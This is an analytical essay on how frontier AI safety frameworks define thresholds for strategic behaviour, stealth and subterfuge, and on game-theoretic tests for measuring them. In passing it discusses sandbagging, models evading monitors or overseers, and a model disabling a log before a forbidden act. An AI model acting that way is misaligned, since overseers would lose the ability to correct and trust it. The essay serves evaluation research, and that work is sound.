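# Testing AI systems for strategic behaviour as a trigger for safety thresholds

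## Capability thresholds and what they say about strategic behaviour

A frontier safety policy sets out in advance which dangerous abilities a developer of highly capable AI models will look for in them, and what it will do if it finds one. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Most of the abilities they list concern what a person could do with a model's help, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended network. A smaller group concerns what a model might do against the people who run it. For these abilities, the companies use the terms "instrumental reasoning" (working out which steps would serve a goal), "goal-directed operation" and "subterfuge".

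These terms all involve strategic behaviour, in the ordinary sense of choosing actions based on what other agents want and will do. To get round its overseers, a system has to take account of what they can see and how they will react. None of the three companies has fixed a test for strategic behaviour in its policy, and it is not obvious that anyone can define it precisely enough to base a safety decision on it.

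### If this ability, then that safeguard

Under these policies, a developer promises to respond in a stated way if a model reaches a stated level of ability, called the capability threshold. The response may be tighter security, limits on use, a new risk assessment or, in the strictest versions, a halt. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with the same idea, promising not to train or release a potentially catastrophic model without protections that kept the risk acceptable.

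Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how evaluations trigger safety measures. Google's staff first identify the main ways a model could cause severe harm. They then define a critical capability level as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause harm in one of those ways. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, they run "early warning evaluations", giving the model the tools and extra computation that later users might give it. They also set an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, so that they are warned before a model reaches it. Reaching the alert threshold triggers a response plan, which usually combines security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) with measures such as monitoring. Someone then has to judge the remaining risk. For a model at a critical level, this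 judgement includes a safety case, which is a written argument, open to assessment, that the risk is now acceptable.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of 1 September 2026, announced that the company's model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so, and therefore needed stronger safeguards. The threshold describes a model that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. People can argue about what counts as "many" or "well-protected", but an evaluator can see whether an attack on a test system worked, whereas tests for strategic behaviour have no such clear outcome.

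### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Capability is what a system can do when it tries, while propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. A model may be able to write a convincing false alibi for a user's crime novel and still never lie to a user in ordinary work.

Evidence about capability and evidence about propensity have different weaknesses. One clear success shows that a system has a capability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the evaluators may have prompted the model badly or given it the wrong tools. Evaluators use the term elicitation for the effort to avoid these mistakes, which are easy to make. Reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its tests lacked basic techniques, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best, or having the model reason step by step. A model might also fail on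 purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Evidence about propensity is limited to the situations the evaluators thought to try, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

Developers mostly define their safety thresholds by capability. They reason that a model that cannot do something will not do it, whatever its inclinations, so a finding of inability covers situations that nobody tested. Google applies this reasoning to models below all its capability levels and treats their risk as acceptable. It considers propensity when deciding whether a model above a level is still safe enough to use, and the role of propensity depends on the kind of risk. When a person misuses a model to attack a network, the person supplies the bad intention, whereas a model that undermines its overseers must have that intention itself. For this second kind of risk, Google allows itself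 to accept a capable model if the model very probably lacks the dangerous propensities.

Strategic behaviour is hard to classify as either a capability or an inclination. If a system is told to win a negotiation, the result roughly measures what it can do. Without that instruction, the result also reflects inclination, so a poor score may come from a weak strategist or from a strong one that tends to be generous. Anyone who proposes a test of strategy for use in a threshold has to specify whether it measures ability or inclination, and then show that the instructions given to the system fit that purpose.

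### A game with two players

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on others' choices, has the most exact vocabulary for describing strategic behaviour. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm or a program. A payoff is a number expressing how good an outcome is for one agent.

Suppose two companies share one large computer, and each has an AI agent to book time on it. Agents A and B each book either the morning or the evening, without seeing the other's choice. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

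| | B books the morning | B books the evening |
|---|---|---|
| A books the morning | 1, 2 | 4, 1 |
| A books the evening | 3, 4 | 0, 0 |

An agent's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. If B books the morning, A should book the evening, which gives it 3 instead of 1. If B books the evening, A should book the morning, which gives it 4 instead of 0. A therefore needs some idea of what B will do to choose well. B should book the morning whatever A does, because it gets 2 instead of 1 if A also books the morning, and 4 instead of 0 if A books the evening. Game theorists say that the morning dominates the evening for B.

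Together, the two imply that B books the morning and A books the evening. Each choice is a best response to the other, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. It is the only one in this game. In each of the other three cells, at least one agent would gain by switching.

A version of A that ignores B considers only its own payoffs. These average 2.5 for the morning and 1.5 for the evening, so it books the morning. B books the morning too, and A gets 1. A version that differs only in also using B's payoffs predicts that B will book the morning, so it books the evening and gets 3.

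This statement is much more precise than anything in a safety policy, but an agent that always books the evening, out of habit or because it saw this exact table in its training data, makes the same choice as a careful reasoner. A single correct move is therefore weak evidence of strategy. A Nash equilibrium is also weak evidence, because two agents can reach one without either having thought about the other.

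The game becomes relevant to safety if B is an overseer who decides which of A's activity logs to read, because A's best action then depends on where the overseer looks. Situational awareness, as the policies use the term, gives A facts about the overseer and the setting, and stealth is A's success at acting on those facts. However, no developer writes its threshold as a game, and a real overseer's payoffs are not specified in advance.

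### The wordings in force

Google's wording has the longest history. Version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, contained two "instrumental reasoning" levels under deceptive alignment, the worry that a model might hide aims its developers did not intend. A model reached level 1 when it had enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further safeguards, Google could no longer rule out the model seriously undermining human control. Level 2 applied when Google could not rule this out even with people or programs monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. Google proposed automatic monitoring of that reasoning for level 1, but it had no remedy ready for level 2 and described it as a research problem.

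Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, kept an approach based on levels of instrumental reasoning but marked it as "exploratory and intended for illustration only". It set no explicit criteria for accepting or refusing the risk, so reaching a level had no definite consequence.

In version 3.1, of April 2026, Google changed to a single "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level. A model reaches this level when its "instrumental reasoning abilities" enable it to "discover and use relevant details of its deployment setting" and "circumvent basic oversight mechanisms" well enough that, without additional mitigations, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google then periodically assesses the remaining risk, including the risk from its own high-risk internal uses of the model. If it finds the risk of internal use unacceptable,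 it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

The level therefore gained consequences, but Google also moved it to a lower category. It is now a "tracked" level, meaning the potential harm is significant but short of severe, and Google defines alert thresholds only for its critical levels. The old level 2 has no successor. The two critical levels above the tracked level are for AI research, one for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress and one for models that could replace a whole research team. A model that could evade people reading its reasoning, but was not a strong researcher, would not qualify for either.

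Google promises early warning evaluations for tracked levels too, but does not specify which evaluations it will use or what score would count. A footnote on safety cases cites *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), by Mary Phuong and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, which presents five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Other laboratories can study these tests, but the framework does not make them, or any result on them, decisive. The cut-off is the phrase "cannot rule out", which describes the assessors' confidence as much as the model. Read literally, the phrase means that a developer with poor tests should reach the level sooner, because it can rule out less. Whether this happens in practice depends on how honest the assessors are about what they don't know.

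Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, includes a threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could commit sabotage that irreversibly makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The most immediate case Anthropic has in mind is AI systems working inside an AI company, where they would have chances to tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their safety.

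The threshold's conditions on reliance and access describe how an organisation uses the model, so a company could cross the threshold by giving an unchanged model more access. This seems to describe the danger correctly, but it means that no test of strategic ability could show on its own whether the threshold had been crossed. The ability condition concerns capability, not propensity, because Anthropic asks what the systems could do "if directed toward this goal", whether deliberately or by accident. The policy specifies the level of ability only as "moderate" and does not define subterfuge.

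Anthropic writes that it cannot at present give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and instead asks developers to make a strong argument for safety. Its original policy was more specific, requiring evaluators to use 1% of a model's training compute for elicitation and to leave a sixfold safety margin. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these figures with general requirements and stopped specifying evaluations in advance. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or set off alarms too early, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling the threshold out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

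The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) illustrates what has replaced the tests. Its assessment of misalignment consists of eight claims with supporting arguments, beginning with the claim that models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The conclusion is expressed in words, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, raised the estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's commitments about how it will respond have also loosened. Since version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Version 3.4 seems to have still been current in mid-November, when Zinner (2026), in *Derived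 from Lagging Indicators*, found no entry on Anthropic's policy page later than the August report.

OpenAI draws the most explicit line between what it can measure and what it cannot. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework tracks a category of risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing technology allows, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement met all five criteria. Long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long chain of harmful actions without human direction) and sandbagging did not, although they are the abilities closest to strategic behaviour. OpenAI studies both as research categories, but they have no High or Critical level and so trigger nothing. Failing one criterion is enough to exclude a category, and OpenAI does not attribute these exclusions to measurability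 alone.

That may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. On the same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the incident, which involved the AI platform Hugging Face, and early signs of Astra's hacking ability as evidence of growing risk. Two weeks later, OpenAI judged Astra under the existing thresholds. At the end of September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered early guidelines for written safety arguments before training runs continue, and described a framework to codify them as work in progress. Like Anthropic, OpenAI is moving away from a fixed list of scores and towards argument.

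### What the law adds

Company policies shaped the first laws on frontier AI, as GovAI notes, and the laws have inherited the vagueness along with the structure.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It names loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, and describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An appendix lists capabilities to consider, such as long-horizon planning and strategising, and propensities, such as collusion and conflict with other AI systems. No company policy comes as close to the subject matter of game theory. The Code also requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities and, optionally, propensities, but it does not specify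 how to measure strategising.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage, and one of the listed routes is a model evading the control of its developer or user. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. These include a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but only outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour. In effect, the law usefully distinguishes a model's capability to deceive from its propensity to do so.

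The table sets the terms side by side. The last row, on automated research, is there for contrast.

| Text | Term | Definition in the text | Test or cut-off in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1 | Instrumental reasoning abilities | None | None |
| Google, version 3.1 | Situational awareness; stealth | One clause each | No deciding test; "cannot rule out" |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Goal-directed operation; subterfuge | None | No test; "moderate" |
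| OpenAI, 2025 | Long-range autonomy; sandbagging | Brief descriptions | None, research categories only |
| EU Code of Practice | Loss of control | One sentence, with examples of sources | Developer must set measurable tiers |
| SB 53 | Evading control | None | Developer must publish its own thresholds |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Dramatic acceleration of AI progress | Twice the baseline rate | A factor of two |

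### What a usable threshold needs

A threshold that other people can check has four requirements. The first is a defined quantity that has a value for each system. Stealth is not yet a quantity, but the share of planted rule violations that a system completes before a specified monitor notices would be one. So would the points that agent A lost by ignoring B. The second requirement is a procedure that others can repeat. It has to fix the prompts, the tools, the amount of elicitation and the number of runs, or two laboratories will get different values for the same model without either making a mistake. The third is a cut-off chosen before the results come in, with a rough estimate of how often the test will err on either side of it. The fourth is a reason to believe that systems above the cut-off can do damage that systems below it cannot.

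Anthropic's threshold for automated research has a quantity, a cut-off and a plausible route to harm, but the procedure for measuring it is a problem. One way to meet the threshold is for AI progress to move twice as fast as it would without significant help from AI. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, for a ninefold effective gain, so two years of progress in one would bring an 81-fold gain. The comparison is difficult because nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without AI. Anthropic revised the definition twice in 2026, in April and July, and said that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

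A model generation then came close to the threshold. Zinner reports that Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, while METR, a non-profit evaluator with access to the unredacted text, calculated 1.97 from the report's figures. METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold in July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations thought it probably had not. On 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than anything it had observed in current ones. Although this was the best-specified threshold of its kind in the policy, informed people could easily dispute a difference of 0.03.

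The terms for strategic behaviour are less developed. Google and Anthropic both start from a harm (undermined control or sabotage) and work backwards to whatever ability would make it possible. This links their thresholds to harm almost by definition, but it doesn't specify a quantity to measure. Game theory starts with the quantity. Agent A's loss of two points is exact and any laboratory can reproduce it, so a developer could already set a cut-off at one point. But the developer would still need a reason to think that a system that books the right slot is better at evading a security team than one that doesn't.

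## Strategic behaviour as responding to other agents' incentives

In the booking game, agent A did better when it used B's payoffs than when it looked only at its own. *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2020) bases its definition of strategic behaviour on that difference. The paper addresses a problem in modelling how people play games. Many models assume that some players do not think about their opponents at all, while others reason in steps, starting from how those players would act (level-k reasoning). The models predict better if these first players follow a richer rule than choosing at random. But a rich enough rule might implicitly involve reasoning about opponents, and nobody had a way to check.

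The definition applies to a behavioural model, which is any rule that takes a full description of a game (the players, their actions and everyone's payoffs) and returns a probability for each action of one player. Write f(G) for the probabilities that rule f gives in game G. The rule is strategic if it meets two conditions:

- It is *other-responsive*: f(G) and f(G′) differ for at least one pair of games in which only the other players' payoffs have changed.
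- It is *dominance-responsive*: f(G) and f(G′) differ for every pair of games, with the same players and actions, in which an action of the player's is strictly dominant in G (better than each alternative, whatever the others do) but strictly worse than some alternative in G′.

Both conditions are deliberately weak. The player need not take the dominant action in G or do anything sensible in G′, as long as its behaviour changes. Wright and Leyton-Brown wanted conditions so weak that nobody could reasonably call a rule strategic if it failed them. Nash equilibrium meets them, and so does quantal response equilibrium, the standard equilibrium model of fallible players, who make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff.

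### One score per outcome

A player following one of the rules that economists usually call nonstrategic can reduce every outcome to a single number and choose using those numbers alone. An optimist picks the action with the best possible outcome for itself, and a pessimist picks the one with the least bad worst case, so both need only their own payoffs. A player looking for the highest total payoff needs only the totals, and one looking for the most equal split needs only the gaps between players' payoffs. Wright and Leyton-Brown call such rules elementary, however complicated the player's calculations with those numbers are.

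A strategic player seems to need two numbers per outcome: the opponent's payoff, to predict what the opponent will do, and its own payoff, to decide how to reply. Limiting it to one number is not enough to prevent strategy, because one number can encode both payoffs. For example, interleaving the digits of 31 and 42 gives 3412, from which a later step can recover both. Unless the definition forbids this "smuggling", every rule counts as elementary and the restriction excludes nothing.

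The 2020 paper requires a score either to depend on one player's payoff alone or to lose information about every player, meaning that for each player there are two outcomes with the same score but different payoffs for that player. Adding the payoffs is allowed, because (3, 4) and (5, 2) both give 7. Interleaving their digits is not allowed, because both payoffs can be recovered from the result. In a 2022 revision, Wright and Leyton-Brown tightened the rule, so that a score combining several players' payoffs must leave an unlimited range of possible values for each of those payoffs. Otherwise a score could obscure a payoff only slightly and still reveal most of it.

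With smuggling ruled out, they could prove that a dominance-responsive rule is strategic exactly when it is not elementary. The total-payoff score illustrates the main step. In one game, Row's action U leads to (5, 2) whatever Column does, and D leads to (3, 4). A second game swaps the two rows. U is strictly dominant for Row in the first game and strictly dominated in the second, but every cell of both games scores 7. A rule that uses only the scores therefore behaves identically in both games, so it is not dominance-responsive. The ban on smuggling guarantees that such a pair of outcomes exists for any score that mixes players' payoffs. If the score is the player's own payoff, the rule does not respond to changes in anyone else's payoffs, so it is not other-responsive. Therefore, no elementary rule can be strategic.

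Conversely, a rule that is dominance-responsive but not strategic cannot be other-responsive. It therefore uses only the player's own payoffs, which makes it elementary by definition.

A modeller can therefore show that a rule is nonstrategic by writing it in the one-score form. Nobody can do that for a large language model, so an evaluator has to judge from its behaviour whether it is strategic.

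### A test with paired games

The definition of other-responsiveness is almost a recipe for an experiment. Keep the system's own payoffs fixed, change what the other player wants, and see whether the system's choices move. Suppose the system plays Row, with these payoffs:

| Row's payoff | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays U | 3 | 0 |
| Row plays D | 2 | 2 |

In Game 1, Column gets 2 for playing L and 0 for playing R, whatever Row does. Game 2 reverses this. U pays better than D only if Row thinks Column will play L with a probability above two thirds. A Row player that expects Column to follow its own interest plays U in Game 1, for 3 instead of 2, and D in Game 2, for 2 instead of 0. One that treats L and R as equally likely plays D in both games, because U then averages only 1.5. (Wright and Leyton-Brown use a pair of this kind in their 2022 proof that players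 who best-respond to self-interested opponents are other-responsive.)

Suppose the system plays U in 80 of 100 runs of Game 1 and in 30 of 100 runs of Game 2, a difference of 50 percentage points. If the system played U at the same rate in both games, the best estimate of that rate would be 110 out of 200, or 55%, and the standard error of the difference would be √(0.55 × 0.45 × 2/100), about 7 points. The observed difference is 7.1 standard errors, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about once in a trillion tries. A 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from 38 to 62 points.

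That calculation assumes that the 200 answers are independent, but a language model's answers can be far from independent. An evaluator might write ten wordings of each game and run each wording ten times. If the system always gives the same answer to the same wording, the evaluator has ten independent observations per game instead of a hundred. With U chosen for 8 wordings of one game and 3 of the other, Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, now gives a probability of about 7%, which most researchers would not call a finding.

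Real models come close to this. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six current models in a two-player game in which Row wants to match Column and Column wants to mismatch. Foster wrote twelve versions of each decision, varying the order of the actions and the letters used to label them. In the two treatments with the larger prizes, Gemma 4, playing Row with reasoning on, gave the same answer in all 40 runs for 65 of 72 prompts. With reasoning off, Nemotron chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was labelled Z than when it was labelled W. Changing the letter thus had nearly as large an effect as the 50-point one in the example above.

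An evaluator therefore needs to average over labels and orders, and to calculate the error from the number of wordings, not the number of runs. The evaluator also needs a control pair, because the definition, read literally, counts any difference in probabilities, and changing any number in a prompt will shift a language model's probabilities a little. These shifts can be large even when they should be zero. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages (2026)* tested five commercial models on games whose payoffs had been multiplied by a constant, and found that their rates of cooperation changed substantially. A suitable control for the games above would add 10 to all of Column's payoffs, which leaves Column's incentives unchanged. Only a shift well beyond the one in the control pair is then evidence that the system responds to those incentives.

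Foster's experiment also contains a paired-games test. When a model plays Column, its own prizes never change, while one of Row's prizes rises from two to four to eight times a base amount. In equilibrium, Column should play Left half the time, then a quarter, then an eighth. With reasoning on, five of the six models played Left less often as Row's prize rose, so they are other-responsive, but none of them followed the equilibrium. Four shifted at the first increase and hardly changed at the second, while GPT-6 Luna fell to 34% and then 23%. The sixth model, Nemotron, stayed at 47% because in 95.5% of its answers it chose whichever action came first.

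Foster told the models what they would earn but did not tell them to earn as much as possible, so his results reflect both capability and propensity. An evaluator testing for a capability threshold would add that instruction and put real effort into elicitation, and Nemotron's results might then be different.

### What a finite test can settle

A system is other-responsive if its behaviour genuinely shifts with others' payoffs in at least one pair of games. One such pair is therefore enough to prove other-responsiveness, even if the system shows no shift in later tests. No number of null results can refute it, because the system might respond to others' payoffs only under untested conditions, such as in games with four players or when the prompt is in Finnish.

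Dominance-responsiveness has the opposite structure because it requires a system to change its behaviour in every reversed pair. A system lacks the property if it behaves identically in even one such pair, so a system that changes its behaviour in a thousand pairs could still fail on the next. Sampling also makes it harder to show that a system lacks the property. If a system plays U in 50 of 100 runs of each game, its true rates might still differ by up to 14 points, so the evaluator can say only that any change is no larger than that.

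A system must be both other-responsive and dominance-responsive to count as strategic, so no finite test can prove that it is. A finite test can show that a system is nonstrategic only by finding a case where it ignores its own payoffs, which violates dominance-responsiveness. It cannot show that the system ignores other agents, which is what a safety team would most like to know. Google's threshold for stealth depends on whether its staff "cannot rule out" serious harm. If a developer used other-responsiveness as the criterion for such a threshold, finite tests could show that a model had reached it but never that a model had not.

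Evaluators usually deal with this by making a narrower claim. They can define a population of game pairs and sample from it at random. If none of 300 sampled pairs produces a shift above a set size, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the pairs in that population would. The result doesn't cover games outside the population, but two laboratories can agree on it.

The 2022 revision made this condition stricter because changing behaviour "in some way" had begun to look like a poor sign of self-interest. In games with two actions, for example, a player that always took its worse action would count as dominance-responsive. Wright and Leyton-Brown replaced dominance-responsiveness with domination aversion. A rule is domination-averse if you can push the probability of any action as close to zero as you like by making some other action better by a large enough margin. A rule that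 is both other-responsive and domination-averse is now "weakly strategic", and every other rule is "strongly nonstrategic".

The revised condition better describes an agent that cares about its payoffs, but no finite test can show that a system fails it. If a system keeps choosing an action that loses it 50 points, someone who believes it meets the condition can always reply that the margin was too small. An evaluator who wants to use the revised condition therefore has to fix the margin in advance, and then a single failure counts against the system again.

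### Hard cases

#### The welfare maximiser

An agent that predicts other people accurately but wants the highest total payoff for everyone is other-responsive but not dominance-responsive. The action that gives the agent its own best payoff can come to give it the worst, and the agent will still choose that action if the others' payoffs change enough to keep the total highest. Under the 2020 definition, this agent is therefore nonstrategic, as is one that chooses by flipping a coin.

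There are two kinds of welfare maximiser here. A naive welfare maximiser finds the outcome with the highest total payoff and plays its part in it, without considering whether anyone else will do the same. This rule is elementary. A forecasting welfare maximiser first predicts what Column will do, then picks the action with the higher total given that prediction. It needs Column's payoffs to make the prediction and the totals to make the choice, so one score per outcome is not enough and the rule is not elementary. The theorem doesn't cover this rule, because it classifies only dominance-responsive rules and this is not one of them.

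The original two games cannot distinguish either of them from a self-interested strategist, but two more games can. Row's payoffs stay the same. Game 3 is Game 1 with 4 points added to Column's payoff whenever Row plays D, so L is still Column's dominant action. In Game 4, Column gets 4 for L and 5 for R if Row plays U, and 0 for L and 4 for R if Row plays D, so R is dominant.

| Row player | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 |
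|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores Column's payoffs, treats L and R as equally likely | D | D | D | D |
| Self-interested, forecasts Column | U | D | U | D |
| Naive welfare maximiser | U | D | D | U |
| Forecasting welfare maximiser | U | D | D | D |

In Game 4, the highest total is 7, when the players choose U and L. The naive agent plays U to try to get it, although Column will never play L. The forecasting agent expects Column to play R, so it compares the totals possible under R, which are 5 and 6. By using a range of games, testers can therefore detect modelling of the other player that the definition's verdict doesn't show.

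The verdict also depends on whose payoffs the evaluator puts in the table. If the total counts as the agent's own payoff, the forecasting agent becomes strategic and the naive one stays nonstrategic, which is surely the correct classification. But the evaluator then has to know what the agent wants, and unknown objectives are a separate problem. For a safety threshold, it would be a mistake to treat a failure of dominance-responsiveness as reassuring, because an AI agent that studied its overseers closely to protect other AI agents, lowering its own task score in the process, would also fail.

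#### The memorised equilibrium

An agent that always books the evening slot because it once saw the answer fails the paired test when the other side's payoffs change. Memorisation is harder to detect if a system has stored the right answers to both Game 1 and Game 2, since it then plays U in one and D in the other. The definition covers only inputs and outputs, so this system counts as other-responsive even though it only looks up answers. Freshly drawn random payoffs make stored answers less useful, and a system that still responds correctly across thousands of them has at least some general ability.

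In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's payoffs are the other's with the sign reversed, so a player can compute the equilibrium from its own payoffs alone. Wright and Leyton-Brown point out that an elementary rule can therefore play such a game perfectly. They still call that rule nonstrategic, because it would treat every other game as zero-sum too. If a model trying to avoid detection and the monitor trying to catch it are in a zero-sum contest, the model could play perfectly with a rule that the definition classes as nonstrategic. The paired test cannot help within that contest, because changing the monitor's payoffs also changes the model's.

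#### A program of a few lines

A simple program can meet both conditions of the definition. It finds the largest payoff Column could get anywhere in the table, assumes that Column will play the action that leads to that payoff, and picks its own best reply. In the four games above, it plays U, D, U, D, exactly like the self-interested forecaster.

d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2026), in *ElementaryNet*, showed how little machinery this takes. They studied GameNet, a neural network that predicts how people play games, and in particular the part of it that was supposed to represent players who don't think about their opponents. They found settings under which that part computes a noisy version of the program just described, using three hidden layers with five units between them, for games whose payoffs lie within fixed bounds and are not nearly tied.

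An even odder program takes the action with its own highest possible payoff and breaks ties in favour of the highest possible total. It never predicts what other agents will do, but it responds to their payoffs when there is a tie and never plays a dominated action, so it too counts as strategic. The 2022 revision acknowledges that elementary rules chained in this way can be weakly strategic, but shows that they cannot reproduce Nash equilibrium or the other standard models.

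A five-unit network should not trigger safety restrictions, even if its behaviour meets the definition of strategic. The definition classifies rules as strategic or not, and Wright and Leyton-Brown left open whether behaviour can be more or less strategic. Other-responsiveness looks like the more demanding half of the definition, but five of the six models Foster tested already showed it when they reasoned before answering. A threshold set there would therefore do little to help a developer identify which current model to worry about.

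### A rival meaning, and games with an end to them

Some economists use "strategic" differently. In a footnote, Wright and Leyton-Brown mention work in which an agent is strategic if it pays any attention to the effects of its own actions, and the opposite of strategic is myopic. An agent can be strategic in this sense even when no other agents are present. LibreTexts' online textbook chapter *Games and Strategic Behavior* takes a similar position, describing strategic participants as people who recognise that their choices will affect others' choices. A wheat farmer who takes the market price as given is not strategic in this sense, while an oil producer who holds back supply to raise the price is.

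Behaviour can be strategic in either sense without being strategic in the other. A robot planning a route through an empty building attends to the effects of its actions but has no opponent to model. In the games above, Row models Column closely but cannot influence it, because they choose at the same moment. The companies' term "instrumental reasoning" is nearer to the rival meaning. A model that switches off a log before doing something forbidden is certainly thinking about effects. It might have a detailed picture of the person who reads the log, or it might have learned only that tasks go better with the log off. A developer could not tell which from a paired-games score, and one who used that score to measure instrumental reasoning would instead be measuring how the model responds to other agents' incentives.

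The formal definition also covers only finite games, which have a fixed list of players and a fixed list of actions for each player, and it takes everyone's payoffs as given numbers. It therefore does not cover setting prices that vary continuously, or negotiating by email, where the possible messages cannot all be listed. Even in a finite game, a language model does not quite fit the definition, because its answer can depend on how the game is described. Averaging over a fixed set of descriptions, as Foster did, solves this problem for practical purposes if everyone uses the same set.

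### How much human play is strategic

A developer might avoid some of these difficulties by comparing models with people, but this requires an estimate of how strategic people are. Chui, Hartline and Wright (2023), in *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, estimated this by fitting a mixture model. They recruited participants online to play 24 games, each with three actions per player and random payoffs. Participants played each game only once, so they had little chance to learn to play an equilibrium.

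The researchers assumed that some of the choices came from nonstrategic play, which they modelled as a weighted blend of choosing for the best case, the worst case, the fairest split, the highest total or at random, with some noise in each. They assumed that the rest came from strategic players who responded, also with noise, to how people actually played. Without classifying individuals, they then estimated the share of nonstrategic choices, the weights and the noise levels that made the recorded choices most likely.

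To test whether the separation between strategic and nonstrategic behaviour captured anything real, the researchers rewrote each payoff as an amount of some good plus a sum of money, then used the models to estimate the good's hidden value. Models with both a strategic part and the blended nonstrategic part had an average error of 5 to 8%. The error was 11 to 14% with the nonstrategic part alone, and about as large for a noisy equilibrium with no nonstrategic part. Pure Nash equilibrium was off by 20% at best and by more than 1,000% at worst. Both kinds of behaviour therefore seem to be present in the data, and leaving either out makes the estimates less accurate.

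The size of each part is much less certain. The estimated nonstrategic share was 42 to 58% in games with unrestricted random payoffs, and 67 to 79% in games the researchers selected so that thinking one step further would change the choice. Some of that spread must come from the method, because changing only the hidden value moved the estimate by up to 16 points for the same recorded choices. More worryingly, in a check in the appendix, the nonstrategic share was about half when Chui and colleagues had the strategic players reply to the observed play, but 80 to 88% when those players replied to the play their model predicted. An evaluator who called an AI system "more strategic than the average person" would first have to specify which estimate of the average person they were using.

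GameNet shows how a loose definition of nonstrategic play can distort such an estimate. Its nonstrategic part could imitate strategic reasoning, so although the network predicted human choices best when its designers treated every player as nonstrategic, this was little evidence that people hardly reason about each other. d'Eon and colleagues replaced that part with one that runs several versions in parallel, each of which first reduces every outcome to a single score. They proved that the new part cannot compute a noisy best reply to any opponent who reliably takes a large enough advantage. The new network predicted human play as well as the old one, but did significantly worse once they removed the layers that model reasoning about the opponent.

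## How many steps of reasoning about others a system performs

A yes-or-no test of strategic play cannot rank the models that pass it. Depth of reasoning might rank them, because it is the number of steps of "I think that you think" a system takes before it acts.

### Levels, mixtures and mistakes

The usual illustration is a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players do not think about the others. If they choose at random, their average is 50. A level-1 player expects this and guesses two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1 and guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. At higher levels, the guesses approach 0, the game's Nash equilibrium.

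A level-k player's action, a(k), is the best response (BR) to the action of a level-(k − 1) player: a(k) = BR(a(k − 1)). The formula doesn't define a(0), so the modeller has to choose it.

Level-k players assume that everyone else is exactly one step behind them. In 2004 Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong relaxed this assumption in their cognitive hierarchy model, where a level-k player believes that the others are a mixture of all the lower levels. If f(h) is the true share of level-h players, the level-k player estimates that share as f(h) / [f(0) + … + f(k − 1)]. f is usually the Poisson distribution, f(h) = e^(−τ) τ^h / h!, where τ is the average number of steps. With τ = 1.5, a level-2 player thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. It expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so it guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7, instead of the 22.2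 it would guess in the level-k model.

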